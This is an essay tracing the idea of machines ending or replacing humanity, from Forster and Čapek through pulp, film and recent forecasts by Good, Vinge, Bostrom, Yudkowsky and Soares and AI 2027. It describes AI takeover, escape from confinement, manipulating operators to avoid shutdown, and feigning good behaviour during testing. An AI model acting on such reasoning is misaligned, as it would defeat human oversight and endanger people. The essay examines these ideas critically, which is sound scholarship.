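In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each alone in a hexagonal cell. A worldwide Machine feeds them, treats their illnesses, plays them music and connects them by sound and picture. Vashti lectures from her armchair and knows thousands of people but has met almost none of them. She is shocked when her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the Earth, says he wants to see her "not through the Machine".

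Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, as Taylor and Dorin note, and the feeble bodies in his story recall *Erewhon*. But he explained the weakness better than Eliot, who attributed it to inherited idleness. In Forster's story, the authorities examine every infant and destroy the ones who promise to be strong, because an athlete would be miserable in a cell. Selective breeding of this kind would make a population weaker.

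Knowledge decays as well. Each technician understands one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. Eventually the Mending Apparatus, which does the repairs, needs repair itself. The music develops a jarring noise, the bath water begins to stink, and a machine that writes poetry starts to produce bad rhymes. People complain about each fault at first, then get used to it. One day the communication system fails everywhere, "and the world, as they understood it, ended".

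Forster added "as they understood it" because other people survive. Kuno has climbed to the surface without permission and seen them living among the ferns. He dies with his mother in the wreck of their city, believing that humanity has learnt its lesson. Only other human beings succeed the dead. The Machine, which never wanted anything, is destroyed along with the people it kept alive.

An essay in UnHerd calls E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" a "chilling prophecy" of present-day decay, and modern readers recognise its video calls. Forster wrote the story before the internet, when he had the telephone and the pneumatic post, and later said he was reacting against one of H. G. Wells's early utopias. A similar plot appears in Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), where people live on a spaceship that looks after them and have grown too fat to walk, and the ship's autopilot refuses to take them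 home.

### The workers revolt

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* John M. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. The factory in the play makes robots from an artificial living substance, not metal. It mixes the substance in kneading troughs and weaves the robots' nerves in a spinning mill, so they are more like Frankenstein's creature than Butler's steam engines. The play appeared in English in 1923 as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in a version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair that cut some important parts.

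Old Rossum, a physiologist, wanted to prove that God was unnecessary by making real people. His successor, the engineer young Rossum, wanted cheap labour. He left out whatever did not help with the work, including pleasure and music, and so "rejected man and made the Robot". When the play opens, a robot costs 150 dollars with its clothes, replaces two and a half workmen and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour. Harry Domin, the general manager, admits that workers everywhere will lose their jobs, but promises that within ten years goods will be almost free and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, answers that there was some virtue in toil and weariness. Helena Glory comes to liberate the robots but marries Domin.

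Ten years later the promise has gone wrong. American workers smashed the robots, the robots received guns to use against the workers, and governments then bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports another week without a human birth. Dr Gall, the chief physiologist, cannot explain it, but he says that people have become superfluous and that one might almost think nature had taken offence. The universities have petitioned for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, the governments want larger armies and the manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". Nobody dares to propose ending production, because people would stone him. Butler's philosopher in *Erewhon* had described a similar trap, in which each buyer gains and everyone loses, but Čapek's characters know they are in it.

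In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Helena burns the only two copies of Rossum's formula so that the robot factory will have to close and children will be born again. That same morning the robots' manifesto arrives, ordering robots to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and return to work. The managers had planned to escape by sea with the formula and dictate terms to the robots, who cannot reproduce and need it to manufacture their successors. Busman, the business manager, tries to buy the managers' lives with half a billion in banknotes and dies on the electrified railing. The robots break in and kill everyone except Alquist, whom their leader Radius spares because he "works with his hands like the Robots".

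The characters disagree about the cause. Gall blames himself, because he secretly made a few hundred robots more sensitive at Helena's request. She had hoped that robots more like people would not hate people, but Domin says, "Nobody can hate man more than man." Busman works out that there is only one altered robot for every million of the old kind and dismisses them as "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of robots, which the managers let the market decide. Both may be right, since Radius is one of Gall's robots and a few hundred leaders are enough when millions follow them.

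A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal, nine million spindles turn day and night, and there is no room left for the goods. Alquist asks whom it is all for. Radius says it is for future generations, but there will be none, because eight million robots have died that year and the last will be gone within twenty years. The robots want Alquist, who is not a scientist, to rediscover the formula by cutting up live robots. When he asks why they killed everybody, Radius says that people who want to be human need slaughter and domination, and tells him to read history.

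Alquist then hears laughter from two robots, Primus and a second Helena, whom Gall modelled on the first. He tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each offers to die in place of the other. He lets them go with the words "Adam—Eve", and the English version ends there. Kamila Kinyon's *The Phenomenology of Robots* (1999) shows that in the Czech he goes on to recite from Genesis and declares that life will not perish but will begin again from love. Selver also cut a robot leader named Damon, who orders the experiments and then dies under Alquist's knife, stammering that it is better to live.

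Čapek had doubts about his hopeful ending. He wrote to his future wife, Olga, that he had been unwell and had searched almost convulsively for a resolution in love. Kinyon finds the ending less comforting than he did, because the verses Alquist recites tell the new couple to subdue the Earth and rule over every living thing, and mastery is what Radius wanted. The robots have also said that their makers left them sterile, so Primus and Helena could have children only by a miracle.

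Explaining this play by its period is more than a guess, because Čapek gave much of the explanation himself. He told the *Saturday Review* in London that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". He described old Rossum as a nineteenth-century materialist and young Rossum as a modern scientist interested only in production. Jordan adds the industrial killing of the First World War and the efficiency movement, which measured workers by their output. *Go to Hell, Robots!*, in Issues in Science and Technology, places the play alongside a bestselling German anthology of 1920, full of poems against the machine age, and Otto Dix's paintings of maimed veterans merging with their artificial limbs. Čapek thought critics made too much of the machines. In a reply that the web page *RUR* quotes, he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

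### Inheritance

American pulp magazines took up the subject in the 1920s. Taylor and Dorin suggest that the first example may be "Automata" (1929) by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, whose machines learn to design their own offspring and take over as the next stage of evolution. Wright meant it as a warning, but John W. Campbell, who later became the most influential editor in American science fiction, told a similar story as something close to good news in *The Last Evolution* (1932).

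Campbell's humans and machines get on well. The machines like to be useful, and people spend their time on games and adventure. The human population still falls from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million by 2500, for no stated reason. The few humans who still do science work alongside the machines and intuitively reach conclusions that the machines work out step by step. Invaders from another star then sweep the Earth with a green ray that destroys everything alive but leaves machines untouched. They do this because they have hardly any intelligent machines of their own and do not realise what they are fighting.

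The machines fight for their makers. They pool their knowledge in a new machine, F-1, which uses an idea about the hydrogen atom from a human scientist named Roal to build a better machine, F-2. F-2 builds weapons too slowly and manages to shield only two people, Roal and his colleague Trest. Shortly before, Trest had said that this was the end. "The end—of man," Roal replied, "But not the end of evolution." Now Roal tells him, "Man is gone, and it is better, Trest." He argues that man was always a parasite, living first on plants and then on machines. In his view, life had to come first because chemicals can combine by accident and a machine cannot, but life's duty was done once it had built machines.

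Roal's argument does not fit the events of the story. He calls humanity a parasite that would have held the machines back and says nature has economically removed it. But the invaders killed the humans, and the machines had just made their greatest advance by following up Roal's idea. Trest asks whether survival is worth it now that everyone else is dead, and his question goes unanswered.

F-2 then builds a huge power plant and uses it to make a being of pure energy, which calls F-2 inefficient and tries to destroy it. F-2 turns a beam from the plant on the creature until it vanishes, then makes a second one, which is benevolent. The second being frightens the invaders into going home, and its kind inherit the solar system. This happy ending depends on F-2 having been stronger than its first attempt, which Campbell passes over in a paragraph.

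The language of parasites was not confined to one political side. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* calls Campbell "an open fascist", and a reader who knows this may hear fascism in Roal's talk of parasites, but Bernal, a Marxist, had called the worker's limbs parasites three years earlier. It is also unclear why succession became attractive around 1930. The Depression had put millions of people out of work, which may have influenced a story in which most of mankind is "quite useless", but this is conjecture.

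Other pulp writers imagined the robots that would succeed humanity. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), robots from a distant planet come to Earth looking for their origins and are surprised to learn that humans made them. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), robots have outlived humanity but cannot build new robots before they corrode. Čapek's robots would face the same problem without Primus and Helena.

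### *R.U.R.* and "The Last Evolution" side by side

The questions about successor, manner, judge and witness that help with Grainville and Mary Shelley work just as well for stories about machines.

| | *R.U.R.* (1920) | "The Last Evolution" (1932) |
|---|---|---|
| Who succeeds humanity? | Robots, who are already dying out, and then perhaps one robot couple | Machines of metal, and then beings of pure energy |
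| How do humans go? | Births stop, and the robots kill everyone but Alquist | Numbers dwindle for four centuries, and invaders kill the rest |
| Who judges the loss? | Alquist calls making robots a crime, while Domin regrets nothing | Roal calls it better, and F-2 agrees |
| Who is left to tell it? | Alquist, to two robots | F-2, in a record sent back through time |

In both stories humanity is fading before anyone attacks it, and neither author explains why. The stories differ in who is to blame. Čapek blames engineers, shareholders, governments and a well-meaning wife, while Campbell brings in invaders so that the machines can inherit without having done anything wrong. If F-2 had killed the last two million people, Roal's verdict would sound like surrender, so a reader inclined to accept it might consider whether it holds without the invaders.

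Alquist's question, whom the work is for, is as hard for the heirs as for the humans. Čapek's robots have no answer, since they know how to produce but have nothing else to live for. F-2 promises to continue "with the spirit of your race" and complete humanity's dreams. Yet some 125,000 years later, F-2 says it is the last being that remembers the struggle and will soon be gone too. It praises its successors as eternal and all-knowing, but doesn't say what they do or whether human beings would have valued it. Campbell's machines do at least live "very happily, and contentedly", so his future is not the unconscious planet that troubled Eliot's Theophrastus.

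Campbell, like Mary Shelley, has to find a reader for a story in which no human readers are left, so he has an energy being carry the record back to the Earth of long ago. Čapek, writing for the stage, had a live audience. In the stage directions at the end of the third act, the robots march straight at the audience until the lights go out.

### Smothering care

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanity survives under the care of androids that never rebel. Sleek and black, they come from another planet to a small American town and offer their services for free. Their maker gave them one rule, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they follow it strictly. Cooking, driving and shaving are dangerous, so the androids do these things for people. Only the androids can open doors. A girl learning the violin gives it up because they play better than she ever will.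 They also treat unhappiness as harm and cure it with brain surgery.

The androids' inventor, Sledge, has fled them and lodges with the hero, Underhill. Sledge tries to destroy their central control from a distance, but his weapon fails. The androids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and full of praise for them. Underhill knows what they do to unhappy people, so he assures them that he is perfectly happy. The story ends with Underhill sitting with his hands folded in his lap.

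Butler's 1863 letter had presented much the same arrangement, with people as well-kept pets, as a comfort. Williamson's version is more frightening because the androids also control how people judge it. Unlike Roal, neither Sledge nor Underhill can give his opinion freely, since Sledge calls the new life wonderful only after his operation and Underhill does so to avoid one. From outside, people would look equally contented whether the machines had made them happy or had only removed their ability to object.

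The androids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" end human freedom without malice. They follow their instruction to protect people from harm, which makes no allowance for risks people choose to take. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, published five years before the story, also put not harming people first, but his robots had a better sense of what counts as harm. Williamson later connected the story with the atomic bomb and with a general feeling that well-intentioned inventions might turn out disastrously.

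### War, and the computer in charge of it

After 1950 the most common ending was war. Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) is set in the ruins of a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and the West. The Western side has gained the advantage with "claws", small robots that hunt anything warm. Taylor and Dorin explain that the claws become too dangerous for their designers to approach, so the designers leave them underground to repair, manufacture and improve themselves. The claws then produce models that look human, including a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear. Soldiers pity the boy and take him into their bunkers. Both armies are nearly gone before the survivors work out that there are several models and that they have not identified the second.

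In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", an American major named Hendricks gives the only rocket to a woman, Tasso, so that she can fetch help from the base on the Moon. Then he sees more Tassos walking towards him and realises that she was the second variety, one of the robot models built to pass as human and kill people. He has sent her to the last safe place humans have. Hendricks takes some comfort from the bomb she carried, which was designed to destroy the other models, because it shows that the machines are already making weapons to use against each other.

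Dick's robots are soldiers, but in the following decade writers imagined machines in command. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles so that no frightened or angry person can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands to talk to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. In the film, Colossus announces that it will abolish war, famine and disease, and tells its designer that he will come to love it. Most people survive but no longer govern themselves, so man has ended if "man" means a self-governing being.

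The computer in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) is similar but does not offer peace. Skynet, a defence network that controls the American arsenal, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war, and its machines hunt down the survivors. The humans eventually win, so Skynet sends a killer back to 1984 to prevent their leader's birth. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked because its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. It was therefore acting partly in self-defence, like Frankenstein's creature, who turned violent after people attacked him.

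Lana and Lilly Wachowski's *The Matrix* (1999) begins after the machines have won. People lie in pods and supply the machines with power, while a simulation persuades them that it is still 1999. The scheme would lose energy, since a human body takes in more energy as food than it gives off as heat. This ending is close to Bernal's human zoo. An agent of the machines says that the civilisation became theirs when they began to think for people. Butler's philosopher had feared the same thing, but expected it to happen without a fight.

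The military and computing technology of the time is surely part of the background to these plots. Nuclear weapons made it possible to kill nearly everybody in an afternoon. By the late 1950s the American air force was using computers to track incoming bombers, and by 1999 millions of people spent their evenings online. But the claim that this technology inspired each particular work is conjecture, and some of the evidence points to other sources. Cameron said that *The Terminator* began with a fever dream of a metal figure coming out of a fire. In *The Matrix*, the Wachowskis put a 1981 book by the philosopher Jean Baudrillard into the hero's hands, and the idea that the visible world may be a deception is as old as Plato.

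The film business probably shaped the genre as much as the technology did. Čapek could kill everybody but Alquist because his play didn't need a sequel. A film that may have sequels needs people for the machines to fight, so in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* the end of man is a threat that a few heroes hold off. The last man, who has nobody to talk to and nothing to win, has nearly disappeared from the best-known stories.

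### Departure

In a smaller group of stories the machines leave. An early example is Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, in which a humanlike race builds a thinking machine and sets it to make better versions of itself. In Taylor and Dorin's account, the resulting machine provides for everyone's needs, and people lose their intelligence and manners, forget how to look after themselves, and worship it as a god. The machine concludes that it is harming them and leaves so that they can learn to live without it. In Forster's story, by contrast, people lose their Machine by accident and die.

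In *Golem XIV* (1981), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a departing machine that cares less about human welfare. Golem is an American military supercomputer that refuses to plan wars because it finds the subject trivial. It lectures scientists on the modest place of human beings in evolution, then falls silent for good. Nobody learns whether it has left, or where it might have gone.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha. She reads a book in a fraction of a second and grows restless. He asks how many other people she is talking to, and she says 8,316, of whom she loves 641. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together for a place she cannot describe to him. No one dies when they leave, and the city continues to function.

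*Her* may seem an odd example of the end of man, because humanity keeps its planet, its numbers and its government. But Theodore loses the belief that a mind greater than his own would care most about him, whether as a master, a victim or a lover. The other plots are a little more flattering to people, since their machines think humans worth killing, keeping or mourning. Jonze said the idea came to him about ten years before the film, when he tried out a chat program online, so by his account it predates the voice assistants that reached ordinary phones two years before its release.

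### The genre in 2025 and 2026

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) mixes several of these endings. Its villain is the Entity, an AI that lives in the world's networks and takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. The Entity resembles Colossus, but no government chose to put it in charge. It also has a cult of human followers who want it to destroy the world, a role that people don't have in Čapek's or Campbell's stories. To survive the war it is planning, it needs a secure data vault in South Africa, so the heroes set a trap for it there and capture it on a storage device. The film ends with the hero, Ethan Hunt, keeping the device, and the audience has to trust him with it more than any state.

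Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released in American cinemas in February 2026, starts with a ragged man walking into a Los Angeles diner. He says he comes from the future and needs a few of the customers to help him save the world from an AI. The time traveller recalls *The Terminator*, while the teenagers who can hardly look up from their phones resemble the people living in cells in Forster's "The Machine Stops". In this film, people already depend on machines before the war begins.

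Neither film has a machine that deserves to inherit the Earth, or a character like Roal who says it is better that way. Campbell's calm approval has become rare in popular cinema, where people who side with the machines are usually villains. Some of the most detailed new stories about the end of man have come from forecasters, who write them as scenarios with dates.

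## How did scientists turn the story into a forecast?

A forecast, unlike a story, needs at least a mechanism, a date or odds. Samuel Butler's letter of 1863 offered a mechanism of sorts but placed the result far in the future. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, suggested it could come sooner. In *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if we could keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to the possibility of the pig or the rat superseding us, which no longer worries us because we have lived with them for so long without their becoming much cleverer. If machines did supersede us, he thought, it would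 almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

Turing gave his reasons in another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Machines would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits, so once machine thinking had started it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage we would have to expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

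Historians disagree about Turing's tone, as they do about Butler's. He told intellectuals not to fear for their jobs, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Some readers take this as polite mockery, and others as satire of educated people who thought no machine could do their work. Turing could have been joking about professors and still have sincerely believed what he said about machines. In a broadcast discussion in January 1952, he guessed that it would take at least a century for a machine to pass for a human being under unrestricted questioning.

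### An invention that makes the next invention

Turing's machines improve by learning and conversation. The theory of runaway growth also needed machines to design their successors. John W. Campbell's F-1 had done so in a 1932 pulp magazine story, and the mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea in lectures in 1949. He thought that an automaton below a certain size can only build automata simpler than itself, while each one above that size could produce others more complex and more capable, and the process could become "explosive". Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of such arguments up to 1993, quotes the passage.

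I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, stated the argument in full. He wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. This might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version that later writers quote. It goes as follows:

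1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

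This argument has two gaps. First, a machine that surpasses any single person does not necessarily surpass the thousands of people who built it using decades of accumulated results. Modern forecasters usually fill this gap by supposing that a company would run many copies of the machine at once.

The other gap in Good's argument is that a machine may be able to improve on itself without improving by much. Suppose that the first machine's successor is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and that each later gain is *r* times the one before. If *r* is one half, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 10/(1 − *r*), or 20. If *r* is 1, ability rises by 10 points in every generation. If *r* is greater than 1, ability rises by more each time, which would be an explosion. An explosion could also happen with *r* equal to 1 if each generation took much less time than the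 last. Good thought that his conclusion followed "unquestionably", but he gave no argument about how large the gains would be, and much of the later debate is about their size.

Good attached a condition to the fifth step. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which implies that people would not know how to control it themselves. Even so, he wanted to build it, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He also judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

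Good kept returning to the question of control, and in 1970, in another passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he explained why nobody should rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who did not mind losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and then imprisoned. This resembles the slow bondage that Butler's philosopher feared in *Erewhon*, except that Good's machine arranges it on purpose.

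Towards the end of his life, Good reportedly reversed his famous opening sentence. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary maker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, quotes a third-person biography that Good wrote when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998. In it he recalled the sentence from the Cold War and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines, and he called us lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat received a copy from Good's assistant. Because he quotes it directly, the claim is credible, but it depends on his account alone. Barrat calls the change a U-turn, but Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, so he had changed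 his mind about how likely it was.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, offered a new timeline at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He called this event the Singularity because our existing models of the world would stop working at that point. Von Neumann had used the same word in conversation in the 1950s, but Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress speeding up.

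Vinge began by comparing how fast different processes solve problems. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die. People test them in their heads, thousands of times faster, and machines would test them faster still. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that does so, a very close connection between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he projected that trend forward.

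The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and no machine would ever wake up.

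By December 2026, Vinge's thirty years are over and his wider range has four years left. Single processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, but manufacturers put more of them on each chip, so total computing power kept rising and did not level off in the way that would have refuted him. Computers now outdo specialists at some intellectual work, including parts of mathematics, and help write the software of their successors. But people still direct that work, and Vinge imagined a change that has not begun, in which developments he might have expected to take a million years arrive within a century. A defender could say that the means to create superhuman intelligence existed by 2023 even if the intelligence itself did not, but that would make the prediction very hard to disprove.

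Vinge later became less insistent. In a talk to a computing conference, he presented the Singularity as one scenario among several and called it "a little extreme" (Vinge, 2005).

The essay's most influential argument may be that nobody can stop the Singularity. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote, because every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage. He argued that a country that banned the work would only ensure that another country got there first. Muehlhauser quotes a similar argument from 1966 by an author named Cade, who wrote that major nations must either hand over their decisions to machines or submit to nations that have done so. The manufacturers in *R.U.R.* faced a similar problem. But a ban might do more than change who wins if rivals could agree to one and check that the others kept to it, a possibility Vinge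 does not discuss.

He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine locked away. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house with limited access to the outside world, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for them would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would eventually find some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Built-in rules would not work either, he argued, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the dangerous version. He counted physical extinction as only one possible result, and thought it might be worse if minds equivalent to ours survived as components of greater ones, doing nothing but signal processing.

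### From rebellion to indifference

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas to a much larger public in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes reading a passage about people who drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". He saw some merit in it before discovering that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Joy thought that the computing power for intelligent robots would be available by about 2030. He feared them, along with engineered organisms and microscopic machines, because all three could copy themselves. He proposed that people give up certain lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

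Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought we had a better than even chance of surviving. Leslie's figure covers every cause of extinction, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from AI, and Joy offers no calculation of his own. In his account, machines still defeat humans as a rival species would, by reproducing faster.

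The philosopher Nick Bostrom changed this part of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his fears as "evolutionary" in their simplest form, but his argument does not require machines to breed or compete. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, sets out its premises separately:

- **Superpower.** A superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including human beings, under its control.
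- **Orthogonality.** Intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach goals, does not determine what the goals are. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
- **Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent continues to exist, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and acquires more resources.

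Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. His best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine has no feelings about people, but it expects them to switch it off, which would stop it from making paperclips. People also take up land, energy and metal that it needs, and their bodies contain usable atoms. The machine therefore kills everyone so that it can make more paperclips.

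The rebels of fiction had motives that an audience could recognise. Radius wants mastery, Skynet defends itself, and Frankenstein's creature avenges his mistreatment. In stories like these, people could have prevented the disaster by behaving better. Kindness would not stop Bostrom's machine, because it has no grievance, and Helena's plan to make the robots more like human beings would help only if it also gave them human goals. There is no Roal to judge that the successors are better, and he would have little to judge, because a planet of paperclips does not continue any human project.

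Some fiction writers had anticipated part of the argument. Jack Williamson's androids follow a benevolent instruction with terrible results. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, a computer program seeks resources, protects itself and fakes its own death to gather strength in secret. Bostrom explained why a machine built for an unrelated purpose might behave like this.

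The argument is weakest in moving from what is possible to what is likely. Orthogonality allows for a kind superintelligence as much as a murderous one, so Bostrom needs a further claim, that people will find it hard to give a machine the goals they want. Critics answer that developers don't pick a machine's goals at random. They train it on human writing, test it, and change what they dislike. Bostrom replies that good behaviour during testing is weak evidence, because a sufficiently clever machine with bad goals would also behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. This is a serious difficulty, but it can make the theory hard to test. If both good and bad behaviour count in its favour, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from examining what happens inside the machine.

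### A statement, a book and a scenario

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, brought the idea into ordinary politics with a one-sentence statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no mechanism, date or probability, which is probably why so many people could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence (Torres 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*).

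Two longer works published in 2025 gave details that the statement had left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. They argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody chooses the aims that form inside. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. A system trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that coincided with helpfulness only during training. They say they cannot predict how it would defeat us, but that a beginner can likewise be sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves.

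Yudkowsky and Soares give no date. Their claim applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. Their critics point out that evolution had no engineers, whereas developers can inspect a system and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while the system is too weak to resist, and that people would get only one attempt at the first system strong enough to win. The argument therefore depends heavily on how sudden the change is, and on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

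*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four colleagues in April 2025, is the most detailed of the forecasts and the most like a novel. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research itself during 2027. One of its systems is found to be pursuing its own aims, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and builds a system it can trust, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. In the other, it keeps racing against China, and the AIs earn everyone's confidence before killing nearly all human beings with biological weapons around 2030. Afterwards they keep some engineered creatures, related to people much as corgis are to wolves, who sit in offices and approve of everything. This ending resembles the future Butler expected in 1863, when he wrote that people would become the machines' dogs.

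The group treated 2027 as a likely year, though Kokotajlo's middle estimate was already somewhat later when the scenario appeared. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The next month the group published a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than their earlier model had, mainly because they now expected less help from partly automated research. This was a large revision for a forecast that looked only two or three years ahead. The group made it openly, as good forecasters should, but the correction would reach far fewer readers than the story had.

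### What AI researchers expect

Individual forecasters differ widely. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with ours, will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's estimate includes some disasters that people would survive. Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 per cent.

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two thirds thought that good outcomes from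 superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so many respondents evidently expected AI to go well while still seeing some risk of extinction.

The answers depended a good deal on the wording of the questions. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same catastrophe happening because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than the median for the broader question. But a disaster from one particular cause cannot be more probable than the same disaster from any cause, so at least one of the two figures must be a poor guide. The dates also changed with the question. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116.

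Most of the people invited did not reply, and being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting. Experts also vary in how well they know the arguments. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because worried people are more likely to study them.

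| Forecast | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | More than half |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Would be "surprised" otherwise |
| Ord, cited by Torres | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within a century | About 10 per cent |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5 or 10 per cent (medians) |
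| Yudkowsky, cited by Torres | Everyone killed | No date | Above 95 per cent |

There are no past cases to count, so these probabilities express how strongly somebody believes something after weighing arguments. They still have some value, since people have to act on such judgements all the time, but a table can make them look more like measurements than they are.

### Will improvement run away?

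The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the intelligence explosion requires a kind of growth that we have good reason to doubt. Ideas become harder to find as a field develops. Economists have estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took about eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Growth also runs into bottlenecks, because a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips. Ability has also tended to rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. These points suggest that *r* in Good's argument may well be less than 1.

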